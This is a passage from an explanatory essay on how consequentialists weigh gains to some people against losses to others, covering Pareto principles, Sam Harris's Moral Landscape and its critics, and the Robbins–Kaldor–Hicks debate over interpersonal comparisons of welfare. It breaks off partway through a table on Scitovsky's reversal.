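# Aggregating conflicting interests in consequentialism: what to do when an action benefits some people and harms others

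## The problem and the terms it needs

Most decisions that affect several people leave some of them better off and others worse off. Moral philosophers and welfare economists, who assess policies by how well people fare under them, have long studied how to judge such decisions. The problem is a particular one for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with those of the alternatives. A consequentialist has to decide which outcome is better, and that is hard when different outcomes are better for different people.

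Suppose a government can build a road that would save 20,000 commuters ten minutes each working day, but twelve residents would lose their homes to it. Each commuter would gain a little, and each resident would lose a great deal. A choice like this, in which one option is better for some people and another is better for others, is a conflict case. Compensation may reduce the conflict without ending it, because some residents would rather keep their homes than take the money, and the taxpayers who fund the payments also lose.

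Governments face conflict cases all the time. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and law reformer who gave utilitarianism its classical form, wanted governments to pursue interests that everyone shares wherever they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, few decisions serve such interests, perhaps only those about national defence and the framework of individual rights. Redistributive policies bring unequal sacrifices and benefits, so a legislator who follows Bentham must impose no more pain on the few than the benefits to the many require, and then subtract that pain from those benefits.

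### What makes an outcome better

Consequentialism does not by itself rank outcomes. Anyone who thinks morality is a matter of promoting good consequences also needs a theory of what is good, according to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020). Most competing theories about conflict cases start from welfare (also called "well-being"), which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship. Bentham and his nineteenth-century successors equated it with pleasure, so they wrote about "happiness" where later authors write about welfare. The road poses the same problem on any of these accounts.

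Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Suppose the government had promised the twelve residents that it would never build on their land. To a welfarist, breaking the promise makes the outcome worse only if it makes somebody's life worse, for instance because people stop trusting the government. Many philosophers think welfarism leaves out too much, but assuming it helps isolate the present problem, because people who agree that only welfare matters still disagree about the road.

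They can disagree about aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses so that several smaller ones can together outweigh a larger one. The commuters' savings total more than 3,300 hours a day, and the dispute is over whether that total can outweigh the loss of a home. They can also disagree about distribution, meaning how much welfare each person has and whether the pattern matters. Some people would object more strongly to the road if the residents were already the poorest people in the district.

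The distribution of welfare is different from the distribution of money and other means to welfare. Bentham thought that each extra portion of wealth adds less to a person's happiness than the portion before. Someone who cares only about total happiness therefore has a reason to move money from rich to poor, even if they don't object to unequal happiness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* likewise says that a utilitarian's dislike of unequal incomes may reflect only an empirical fact about what income does for people.

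Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* has separate headings for consequentialism, hedonism (the view that welfare is pleasure), aggregation, maximising and impartiality. Many rival accounts of conflicting interests keep consequentialism and impartiality but change how they combine individuals' welfare to reach a verdict.

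### Whose welfare counts, how it compares and how it combines

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick identified several questions raised by the phrase "greatest happiness", including whose happiness counts. He answered that every sentient being's happiness counts, including that of animals, and he thought that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness.

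Another question is how one person's gain compares in size with another person's loss. Sidgwick saw that utilitarians have to assume a common scale for weighing any pleasure, at least roughly, against any other pleasure or pain. Without such a scale, he wrote, trying to make the sum as great as possible would be "a mathematical absurdity".

That leaves the question of how the gains and losses, once compared, combine into a verdict. This is a separate question from how to compare them, as we can see from the road example. Suppose everyone agrees that all 20,012 people count, and that losing a home is a thousand times as bad for a resident as saving ten minutes a day is good for a commuter. One official adds up the commuters' gains to get 20,000 units and the residents' losses to get 12,000, so she favours the road. Her colleague accepts every figure but opposes the road, because no commuter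 stands to gain anything close to what each resident stands to lose. More information about the commuters or the houses would not settle their dispute, because they disagree only about how to combine the gains and losses.

### "Everybody to count for one"

The usual slogan for impartiality is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". John Stuart Mill attributed it to Bentham in *Utilitarianism* (1861), but the attribution is shaky. Guidi reports in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* that the only similar wording in Bentham occurs in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which the young Mill edited. Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, could not confirm Mill's wording in Bentham either.

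The idea is certainly Bentham's, though. In a 1789 manuscript on political representation, he wrote that everyone has an equal right to all the happiness of which his nature is capable. He distrusted talk of rights, so he restated the rule in terms of a benevolent superior being with no personal stake in anyone. This being would take as much pleasure in one person's happiness as in anyone else's equal happiness, and would value greater happiness proportionally more. Guidi finds two requirements in the passage: it makes no difference whose happiness it is, and equal amounts get equal weight. Bentham added that since nobody can determine how much happiness different people are capable of, a legislator should start by assuming that everyone has the same capacity.

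Mill went further and held that equal counting is part of what the principle of utility means. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had objected that utilitarians rely on an unstated prior principle, an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that utilitarians assume only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whether the same person or different people feel them. He said the only prior principle this implies, if any, is that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness as they do to other measurable quantities.

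Sidgwick was less sure that one principle was enough. The same amount of happiness can be spread over the same number of people in many ways, and he wrote that the utilitarian formula "seems to supply no answer" as to which is best. He thought this gap mattered in practice, because estimates of happiness are so rough that two options will often look equal in total. He proposed filling it with a principle of equality, on the ground that treating people alike needs no special justification. However, this principle only breaks ties between options whose totals look the same.

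Guidi takes Mill's side against Sidgwick. If everyone has the same capacity for happiness and each extra portion of wealth does less good than the last, the division of wealth that produces the most happiness also makes people equally happy, so no second principle is needed. The argument works where a government can divide the means of happiness as it likes. It does not help much with the valley, where the government either builds the road or doesn't, and neither choice spreads the benefits evenly.

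How much the slogan settles depends on how strongly one reads it. On the weakest reading, it is a reminder to leave nobody out of the calculation, and a large enough gain to others can still override anyone's interests. Commentators usually read it this way, according to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009). Even this reading rules out ignoring a minority. Bentham came to distrust the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" because it could seem to license any sacrifice by a minority for a majority. He argued that a legislator who counts only the majority's feelings may well reduce the happiness of the whole community. So the residents' losses go into the calculation however few residents there are, but they may still lose their homes.

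A somewhat stronger reading of impartiality adds symmetry between persons, so that if two people swap places and nothing else changes, the outcome is just as good as before. Economists build this into a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes based on each individual's level of welfare. Very different formulas satisfy this condition. A formula can add up everyone's welfare, use only the welfare of the worst-off person, or, perversely, use only that of the best-off person. Impartiality in this sense therefore settles whose welfare counts but not how to combine gains and losses.

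On a still stronger reading, "equal consideration" means that a benefit to one person matters just as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term this way in its list of the claims that make up classical utilitarianism, and contrasts it with putting more weight on the worse off. This requires much more than symmetry, since a person who gives extra weight to the worse off can be perfectly impartial, as she would give the same extra weight to anybody equally badly off. Mill assumes the stronger claim when he appeals to arithmetic, but someone can accept that no person is special without accepting it. Earlier in *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick treated the axiom that similar cases deserve similar treatment as common ground between utilitarians and their opponents, and thought that utilitarianism needed a further axiom, of rational benevolence,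 as its basis.

### Better outcomes and right acts

Ranking outcomes is different from judging acts. Critics of Bentham's slogan complained that people do more good when they favour their own families and friends than when they spread their efforts evenly. Sidgwick replied, in a passage that Ben-David quotes, that the slogan only makes the ultimate end precise. One person's happiness is as large a part of the general happiness as another person's equal happiness. Which rules of conduct best serve that end is a separate question, and parents who look after their own children first may serve it very well.

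Consequentialists connect the two judgments by making the rightness of an act depend on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. On the maximising version, the right act is the one with the best outcome. Other moral theorists deny the connection. They may grant that the road would give the valley more welfare, better distributed, and still hold that the government wrongs the twelve residents by evicting them. So a person who feels that the eviction is wrong is objecting to a way of ranking outcomes only if they think the outcome is worse. They may instead think that the outcome is better and the act wrong anyway.

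### Ann, Ben and Cal

The road example involves too many people and unknowns for exact comparison. A smaller case has three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and three options, S, Q and R. The numbers measure welfare on a common scale, so a point for Ann is the same amount of welfare as a point for Cal. They don't measure money, but they already include any effect it has on each person's welfare.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
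|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under S | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Welfare under Q | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Welfare under R | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Change from S to Q | +7 | 0 | −1 |
| Change from S to R | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| Change from R to Q | +10 | 0 | −3 |

Ann's and Cal's interests conflict over every pair of options, because Ann does best under Q, then S, then R, and Cal's order is the reverse. Symmetry between persons implies that an outcome with welfare (2, 5, 9) would be just as good as S, but it does not help to choose among Q, R and S, because none of them is a rearrangement of another.

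The upper rows of the table give levels of welfare and the lower rows give changes. The distinction matters because theories use the two differently. The changes from S to Q are a gain of seven and a loss of one. The levels also show that Cal, who bears the loss, had only two points to begin with. Unlike levels, changes depend on the starting point, so Cal loses a point if S is the status quo and we choose Q, but gains one if Q is the status quo and we choose S.

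The population is fixed, meaning that the same three people exist whichever option anyone chooses. Total happiness is therefore always three times the average, and the two measures rank the options identically. When a choice affects how many people will live, the option with the greatest total may have a lower average than another option, because the extra people add happiness of their own but leave less for the rest. Sidgwick thought many utilitarians had overlooked this complication.

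Ben has five points under every option, so the choice doesn't make him better or worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a principle that people need have no say in decisions that don't concern them, which would let us leave Ben's welfare out of the reasoning. An egalitarian who cares about how people stand relative to one another might not accept this, because Cal is one point behind Ben under R, three behind under S and four behind under Q.

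## Standards that apply only when everyone gains or everyone loses

Ann and Cal disagree about every choice among S, Q and R. When nobody disagrees about a choice, a consequentialist can say which outcome is better without weighing one person's interests against another's. The rules for such cases are called Pareto principles, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923).

According to the weak Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. Under the strong principle, it is enough that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. A change that meets this second condition is a Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto optimal, or Pareto efficient, if no Pareto improvement on it is available.

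These principles appeal to people who doubt that anyone can measure one person's gain against another's loss. That doubt became common among economists in the 1930s. According to Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), welfare economics from the 1940s onwards used the Pareto comparison as its only basic test of social improvement.

Neither principle ranks S, Q and R. Ben has five points in all three, so no switch between them makes everyone better off, as the weak principle requires. The strong principle doesn't require Ben to gain, but every switch that helps Ann hurts Cal, and vice versa. If these are the only options, all three are Pareto optimal. A fourth option, T, would give Ann 10 points, Ben 5 and Cal 2. The strong principle ranks T above S, since Ann gains a point and nobody loses. The weak principle doesn't, because Ben and Cal gain nothing. Neither principle ranks T against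 Q or R.

Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many famous authors state the strong principle incorrectly, requiring only that the change be "not worse" for everybody else when they should require it to be "at least as good". The two differ when a person's options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better for her but they aren't exactly equal. For example, a career in law and a career in music might be incommensurable for her, in which case a slightly higher salary in law would not settle which is better.

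Suppose X is better than Y for Ann, Y is better than Z for Ben, and Z is better than X for Cal. In every other comparison, as with law and music, neither option is better for the person and the two aren't equally good. The "not worse" wording then implies that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Hedden rejects that wording because betterness can't be circular. The problem doesn't arise for S, Q and R, because all the welfare levels in that example are on one scale.

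### How often interests agree

Suppose a decision affects ten people, and each is as likely to gain as to lose, independently of the others. Everyone gains in one of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely patterns of gain and loss, and everyone loses in another, so the chance that they all gain or all lose is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. Each extra person halves that chance. For the 20,012 people affected by the road, it is a decimal with about 6,000 zeros after the point.

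People's interests are often correlated. A war harms almost everybody, and officials usually try to design policies that do more good than harm. But a policy that is good for most people may not be good for everyone. If each person has an independent 90% chance of gaining, ten people all gain about 35% of the time, and a hundred people all gain about once in 38,000 cases.

The strong principle applies more often, because people unaffected by a decision can't block it. Still, *Equity and the Pareto Principle* (2023) concludes that very few trades are Pareto improvements once we count everyone they affect, and that no large-scale policy comes to mind as an example. It illustrates this with a private trade, the kind of case that seems most likely to satisfy the principle. Fred and Roger freely agree to an exchange, so each presumably expects to gain, but Roger is selling a slave, Shalimar. Kanbur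 (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, likewise thinks that almost every policy leaves somebody worse off. These judgments come from experience, not counts, but counterexamples are hard to think of. Even a vaccine that saves thousands of lives costs taxpayers money and takes business from somebody.

How often people's interests agree also depends on what they care about. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, first considers people who care only about their own goods and always want more. One person can then keep getting richer while everyone else's consumption stays the same, and every step is a Pareto improvement. He then considers people who care about their consumption relative to the average. If three people consume 10, 20 and 30 units, the average is 20 and their relative positions are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the poorest person's consumption rises to 16,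 the average rises to 22 and the other two people's positions fall to about 0.91 and 1.36. Every outcome is Pareto optimal in this case, because the relative positions always add up to three and nobody can rise unless somebody else falls.

Markey-Towler thinks this second case describes the real world, and infers that economists can never recommend a policy without deciding who should lose. The mathematics is right, but the evidence that people care about their relative position doesn't show that they care about nothing else. A person cured of malaria is better off even if everyone around her is cured too. Still, some concern for relative position makes unanimous gains rarer than income data alone would suggest.

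### Harris's argument from the worst possible misery

The best-known recent attempt to build on unanimity is *The Moral Landscape* (2010) by Sam Harris, an American writer trained in neuroscience. Harris wanted to show that moral questions have true answers and that science can in principle find them. His argument, as he summarises it himself and as Warren, in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

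1. We can conceive of a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can.
2. That world is worse than one in which the same creatures flourish, and a change that leaves everyone worse off is bad.
3. So there are truths about what is better and worse, and they are truths about the well-being of conscious creatures.
4. The well-being of conscious creatures depends entirely on facts about their brains and their surroundings.
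5. Science can study those facts, so it can in principle answer moral questions.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Facts Fetish*, a review from November 2010, accepts the first two steps. He finds the claim that universal misery is worse than universal happiness as obvious as the claim that elephants are larger than mice. He also agrees with Harris that demanding a proof of this means asking for more than any science could supply for its own starting points. Anyone who holds that no value judgment is true therefore has to explain away a very plausible counterexample.

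The third step moves from the claim that well-being matters to the claim that nothing else does. Warren compares it to a mechanic who is asked to align a car's wheels, change its oil and fix its radio, but who sprays the engine with rust treatment instead. The mechanic argues that a completely rusted car is the worst possible car and that any added rust makes a car worse, so questions about a car's condition are questions about rust. Even if both premises are true, a car's condition also depends on other things, such as whether its radio works. Similarly, universal misery could be the worst possible world even if justice or freedom also mattered.

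Blackford (2010), in *Book review*, adds that Harris presupposes the value of well-being rather than discovering it by science. Whether that is a fault depends on what one means by "science". The objection makes little difference here, because welfarists also disagree about cases where some people gain and others lose.

Suppose Harris is right about welfarism. Let W be the worst possible misery for Ann, Ben and Cal, where each has a welfare level of half a point. We can score the options by adding the three welfare levels or by multiplying them.

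| Option | Ann, Ben, Cal | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | ½, ½, ½ | 1½ | ⅛ |
| S | 9, 5, 2 | 16 | 90 |
| Q | 16, 5, 1 | 22 | 80 |
| R | 6, 5, 4 | 15 | 120 |

Both formulas put W last, as Harris says they should, but they rank the other three options in opposite orders. The sum gives Q, S, R and the product gives R, S, Q. Any social welfare function that rises whenever one person's welfare rises and the others' stays the same will also put W last, because it gives a higher score to an outcome in which everyone is better off. Agreement about universal misery therefore can't help us choose among these functions. Even the perverse formula that counts only the best-off person's welfare puts W last, because the highest level of welfare rises when everyone gains.

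### How Harris answers his critics

Several critics noticed this gap. The physicist Sean Carroll, in a post also titled *The Moral Landscape*, wrote that the "real problem" of balancing different people's interests "is completely ignored". Carroll admitted that he had not found time to read the book carefully, and "completely" is too strong. According to Nagel, Harris mentions the problem of harming one innocent person for the greater benefit of others, but passes over it as a difficult question. Nagel also quotes Harris's hope that "Most boats will surely rise with the same tide", for instance through clean energy, cures for disease and less spending on weapons. Nagel agrees that we should look for such policies, but says that they won't remove conflicts of interest.

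Nagel identifies a related mistake in Harris's treatment of justice. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a just society need not have the greatest total welfare, and Harris took this to mean that justice might be bad for everyone. But a society can have less total welfare without everyone being worse off. R has seven fewer points in total than Q, but Cal is three points better off in R, so a person who prefers R is not asking everyone to be worse off for the sake of a principle.

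In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) replies mainly with an analogy to health. He points out that nobody can define health exactly, no experiment proves we should value it, and some people don't care about it, yet medicine is still a science. He thinks well-being is in the same position, and that Carroll's complaint about the lack of a "unit of well-being" would count equally against the study of depression.

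The analogy is a fair answer to the complaint that well-being is too vague to study, but not to the complaint about balancing, because medicine has that problem too. Suppose there are two plans for using scarce drugs. The first would give Alice fifty more healthy years and her neighbour twenty, and the second would give Alice thirty and her neighbour thirty-five. The first plan produces more healthy years in total, but under the second the person who gets fewer years gets thirty instead of twenty. A doctor could know every fact about both patients and still not know which plan to choose.

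The example of Alice comes from an exchange between Harris and Blackford. In Blackford's version, one action would produce slightly more well-being overall but cause considerable suffering to Alice's child. He argues that Alice can choose the other action without making any mistake about the world, and that most people wouldn't consider her immoral. Harris replies that Alice might be less healthy in the healthiest possible world than she could have been otherwise, although he thinks this is unlikely. He asks "So what?" and argues that it is still an objective fact that people can live in ways that lead to that world or in ways that don't.

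Part of this disagreement is about right action, namely whether Alice has to promote the best outcome. But Harris's reply also assumes that one world is the healthiest even when Alice's health conflicts with other people's. If one world is healthier for everyone than all the others, it is clearly the healthiest. Otherwise, we need a rule for combining different people's health before we can say which world is healthiest. That rule might be objective, but Harris would have to argue for it, and his appeal to the worst possible misery doesn't support one rule over another.

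The same difficulty affects his central image. Harris pictures the possible states of the world as a landscape whose height is well-being. He allows that it may have many peaks, and that people heading for different ones might never settle their dispute. He denies that this is relativism, because there are far more valleys than peaks and some directions are wrong. He seems right about the valleys. But a landscape has a single height at each point, whereas S, Q and R each consist of three people's levels of welfare. Q is the highest of the three by the sum of those levels and the lowest by their product. People who disagree about Q and R disagree about how to measure height, not about which of two peaks of known height to climb.

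Harris argues that conflicts of interest are rare or shallow, and if he is right, he can avoid much of this problem. He thinks people are similar enough that, if they could sample every kind of experience, they would mostly agree about which were best. Where someone's tastes depend on others' misery, he imagines painlessly changing those tastes. His example is the North Korean ruler Kim Jong Il, whose cognac tastes better to him while millions starve. Changing tastes might remove conflicts that come from cruelty, but people would still have conflicting interests over scarce medicine.

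In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) argues that the best possible world for him is very likely "(nearly)" the best for everyone else. He also imagines a button that would slightly improve everybody's character, abilities and life, with no bad effects ever, and asks what more we could need to say that someone should push it. Perhaps we need nothing more for that button, but the argument relies on its harming no one, and by writing "nearly" Harris concedes that other buttons would leave some people worse off.

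By then the problem had also come up in a competition Harris ran for the best short refutation of his book. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014) includes a report by Blackford, who judged more than 400 entries. Some entrants asked whether accepting that universal agony is bad commits anyone to maximising total or average well-being, and whether it could yield a ranking of all the less extreme situations. Harris answered that the well-being of the whole group is the only global standard for judging outcomes. He compared the known paradoxes about collective well-being to Zeno's paradoxes of motion, which never gave anyone a serious reason to doubt that things move. However, mathematicians resolved Zeno's paradoxes by showing how to add up an infinite series. Harris needs a comparable account of how to combine different people's welfare, and the phrase "the well-being of the whole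 group" does not provide one.

### Whether a loss to everyone is always bad

The Pareto principles are narrow, and Warren also challenges their truth. He imagines an afterlife in which history's worst people live about as comfortably as middle-class Americans. You can press a button that adds one small misery to each of their lives, with nothing to make up for it. A mouse bites Hitler's toe, Pol Pot catches a cold, and Stalin's wifi keeps cutting out. Everyone in that world would be worse off, so even the weak Pareto principle implies that the outcome would be worse. Warren expects many readers to feel tempted to press the button anyway, because it seems unfair that such people should live as if they had done nothing wrong.

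A welfarist can reply that the temptation comes from habits that make sense only on earth, where punishment deters crime and may comfort victims. Punishment does neither in the example, but people may find it hard to set those effects aside. Warren doesn't need the temptation to be correct, because Harris treats his premise as self-evident. If a thoughtful person can hesitate over the button, it isn't self-evident that every loss to everyone makes the world morally worse. The example is a weaker objection to Harris's first comparison, because the worst possible misery for everyone includes the misery of infants. Somebody who thinks that tyrants deserve a cold can still think that world is terrible.

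However, *Pareto Principle and Competing Principles* (Kaplow 2008) surveys work which indicates that the Pareto principle conflicts with every principle that isn't welfarist, including principles of desert. Suppose somebody thinks that one outcome is better than another because it is more just, although everyone has the same welfare in both. Now suppose that everyone in the less just outcome is made very slightly better off. If justice has any real weight, a small enough benefit won't outweigh it, and this person will still prefer the outcome that is worse for everyone. They can avoid this only by using justice just to break ties.

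A believer in desert might take this as a reason to give up the Pareto principle, and a welfarist as a reason to give up desert. The result doesn't favour either response, but it means that the Pareto principle isn't common ground among all moral views. Most of them do accept it when nobody involved deserves to suffer, as in the case of Ann, Ben and Cal.

### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A ranking is incomplete if it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The strong principle does not make S and Q equally good. If they were equal, then T, which is better than S, would also be better than Q. But the principle doesn't rank T and Q, because Ann does better in Q than in T and Cal does worse.

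Adding symmetry between persons to the Pareto comparison lets us rank a few more pairs of outcomes, but not the pairs at issue here. Someone with no further standard would still have to choose between the outcomes. As Sen says, a further standard is clearly needed, because the Pareto comparison does not take distribution into account.

An agent who relies on the strong principle can at least rule out dominated options. One option dominates another if choosing it instead would be a Pareto improvement. T dominates S, so nobody should choose S when T is available. This is useful because committees sometimes adopt plans that are worse for everyone concerned than another plan, and they can find the better plan without agreeing about fairness.

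One possible policy is to permit every option that is not dominated. A consequentialist might well adopt it on the grounds that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. The policy lets the agent choose Q, R or T. It would also let the agent move from S to an outcome that gives Ann a tenth of a point more and takes away nearly everything Cal has, if those were the only two options. An official following this policy could favour her friends every time and truthfully say that no alternative would have been better for everyone.

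The policy can also lead to pointless losses over a series of choices. Suppose an agent starts at T and may move to R, which is worse for Ann and better for Cal. Later the agent may move from R to S, which is better for Ann and worse for Cal. The policy permits both moves, but S gives Ann one point less than T and gives nobody more. The agent could avoid such losses by refusing any option dominated by one already given up, but this would not protect Cal.

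The other policy is to permit only Pareto improvements on the status quo. This rules out harming Cal for Ann's benefit, but it does so by giving everyone a veto. If S is the status quo, Cal can block Q because he would lose one point, even though Ann would gain seven. He could still block it if he stood to lose a thousandth of a point. If Q is the status quo, Ann can block every attempt to raise Cal above one point. The policy therefore leads to three different choices among the same three options, depending on where people start, even though the welfare levels, on which a welfarist's judgment is supposed to depend, are the same each time.

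This is why people with egalitarian views often dislike the policy. As a young economist, Kanbur was outraged that nobody could call it an improvement to take a dollar from a billionaire and give it to a pauper. He liked a remark he heard Sen make at a seminar: "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." A country in which one family owned everything would be Pareto optimal if the others could be fed only by taking something from that family.

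It is also unclear what counts as the starting point. A reviewer of *Equity and the Pareto Principle* said that when a university hires the best applicant, the others are not worse off, because none of them had the job to begin with. The paper replies that a rejected applicant has lost an opportunity, and that people readily understand the complaint "She got the job at my expense". Whether the appointment is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on how we describe what people start with.

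Even when the starting point is clear, a Pareto improvement may not be what we should do. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* compares an action that would help one person slightly with an alternative that would help someone else a great deal, when neither makes anyone worse off. It would be strange to have a duty to do the first simply because it is a Pareto improvement. The order in which opportunities come up can also matter. Starting from S, we could give one extra point to Ann or to Cal, but perhaps not to both. In that case, once we have helped one of them, the policy forbids us to switch to helping the other instead.

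The Pareto principles only rank outcomes. They don't imply that we may choose as we like among options they leave unranked, or that we must leave things as they are in such cases. A consequentialist has little reason to accept the second policy as a basic rule, since an outcome doesn't become better by being the current one. There may be good practical reasons for caution, such as the distress that sudden losses cause, but a complete list of people's welfare would already include that distress.

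### Kanbur's return to near-unanimity

After rejecting the Pareto test, Kanbur adopted the usual alternative in economics, a formula that gives more weight to the gains and losses of poorer people. He came to doubt it because the losers from economic reforms are often poor themselves. If poverty falls in India and China but rises in Africa, a global index may still improve, and he was uncomfortable with letting the gains in India and China offset the increase in African poverty.

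Kanbur illustrates the worry with two equally poor people. One reform would make the first person better off by 100 and the second worse off by 30, reducing their combined shortfall from the poverty line by 70. A redesigned reform would give each of them 30, reducing the shortfall by only 60, since the redesign costs 10. He prefers the redesigned version because no poor person loses. He says he could construct a similar example against any formula in this family, however much extra weight it gives to the poorest.

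The Pareto principles don't support this preference by themselves. The redesign is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, unlike the original reform. But the two people's interests conflict when we compare the reforms with each other, because the first person is better off by 70 under the original and the second is better off by 60 under the redesign. To favour the redesign, we have to measure losses from where people are now. Kanbur gives both a moral and a practical reason to care about such losses. The practical reason is that losers tend to fight reforms, which uses up resources and may prevent the reform.

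His solution is to combine policies into packages. A government that opens its markets to trade can pay short-term compensation and retrain the people who lose their jobs, and one that sells a public utility can protect the service for poor customers. The losers actually receive the money, unlike in tests that require only that the winners could afford to pay them. Because designing a package for every reform would be slow and require a lot of information, he also proposes a general system of transfers that keeps everyone above a social minimum. He thinks governments with such a system could mostly judge individual reforms by their total gains, although losers above the minimum might still need separate compensation to stop them from blocking a reform.

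When a good package is available, this is an attractive way to handle a conflict case, because it replaces the original options with a better one. The hard case is when the only choices are no reform and the reform that gives 100 and takes 30. Kanbur accepts that his stance risks paralysis, and replies that a value judgment "cannot be held hostage to practicality". But he also says he puts "special weight" on policies that leave no poor person worse off, which is less than a veto. A veto would let a trivial loss to one poor person block large gains to a thousand others. With only a special weight, a large enough gain can outweigh the loss, and we have to say how large that gain must be.

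Kanbur does not strictly follow the Pareto standard, since he would still take from the rich to give to the poor where the rich could not block it. His social minimum requires such a transfer, and the taxpayers who fund it would lose when the government introduced it. The system that is supposed to bring later reforms close to unanimity is therefore not a Pareto improvement itself. To defend it, he has to compare what the taxpayers lose with what the poor gain.

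## Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

The traditional defence of transfers like Kanbur's is Bentham's argument that a pound is worth more to the poor than to the rich, so the transfers raise total welfare unless they reduce production too much. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) reported in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that most English economists treated this conclusion as an axiom, but he thought no science could support it.

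### Robbins's doubt

Robbins accepted that each person values an extra pound less as their income rises. But the argument for redistribution depends on a different comparison, between the value of a pound to a rich person and its value to a poor person.

He thought no test could compare two people's satisfaction. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers bread to meat at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about how the satisfaction A gets from an income of £1,000 compares with what B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied and neither can look into the other's mind. Examining their blood wouldn't help either, because it would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

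Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We could laugh at him or say that his view leads to injustice and civil strife, but Robbins thought we could not show that he was wrong. Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. Robbins considered this assumption a convention that one might defend as convenient or morally required, but not as a scientific finding.

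Many readers thought Robbins was telling economists to stop making such comparisons. He corrected them in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment (reprinted in 1997), saying that the dispute had very slender practical implications. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the comment at length. Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found it morally revolting, in most cases, not to treat people as if they were equal. He only wanted economists to state their assumption, by saying that a transfer increases social welfare if people have equal capacities for satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said again in 1981 that comparisons were useful and necessary, and that he had meant to clarify their status.

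Scarantino argues in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that many of Robbins's critics in the 1930s understood him well enough but disagreed that economics could or should do without values. Others disputed his claim that comparisons between people are value judgments. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950 that they are empirical judgments, and that people's reactions to changes in income show that a pound means more to the poor.

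Little's view on this seems right. We can't prove that two people with similar injuries are in similar pain, but their nervous systems are alike, they behave alike, and the same drugs help them both. These similarities are evidence against the visitor's claim unless he can explain why the other caste shows every sign of equal enjoyment and distress. Robbins asked for a refutation, which is more than we require for most questions about other minds. Applied strictly, his standard would also stop us from knowing that other people feel anything.

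Robbins also conflates the idea that people have roughly equal capacities for satisfaction with the idea that governments should treat them as if they did. Someone could hold the second idea whether or not the first is true, and Robbins's moral revulsion suggests that he did.

### Tests that avoid comparisons

If economists couldn't compare one person's gain with another's loss, it was hard to see how they could recommend anything. The economist Roy Harrod raised this problem in 1938 with the example of the Corn Laws, British restrictions on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' incomes. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* summarises Harrod's argument that we can say the community gained more than the landlords lost only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense. Harrod concluded that if Robbins ruled that out,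 the economist as an adviser was "completely stultified".

Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary. On his test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off themselves, even if they never actually pay the compensation. The change in Harrod's case passes if consumers could pay the landlords enough to make up for the lost rents and still be better off thanks to cheaper bread. To apply the test, we only have to ask whether each person would be better or worse off than before.

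Kaldor had learned economics from Robbins, and Scarantino says that he and John Hicks belonged to the circle that met at Robbins's weekly seminar in London. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, welcomed Kaldor's test as a way out of the difficulty. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that work on different principles. One can combine the readings only by weighting them, and he saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another, even if the weights were equal.

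*The Paretian System*, HET Website's online history of the debate, describes a variant, also named after Hicks, in which a change passes if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up. The bribe would have to leave the gainers at least as well off as they would be with the change, and the losers better off than they would be with it.

We cannot tell from the welfare levels alone whether either test supports moving from S to Q. Ann gains seven points and Cal loses one, but we would need to know whether Ann could give Cal enough money to bring Cal back to two points and still have more than nine herself. If she could, the move passes Kaldor's test, even if a point for Cal were worth a hundred of Ann's, because the test does not compare the value of their points.

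### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can contradict itself. Suppose a government is choosing between options X and Y, which affect two people, Dan and Eve. Each option comes with a certain stock of goods, which the government could redistribute afterward.

| Option | Dan and Eve as things stand | Dan and Eve after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 2 | 4, 5 |
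| Y | 3, 4 | 7, 3 |

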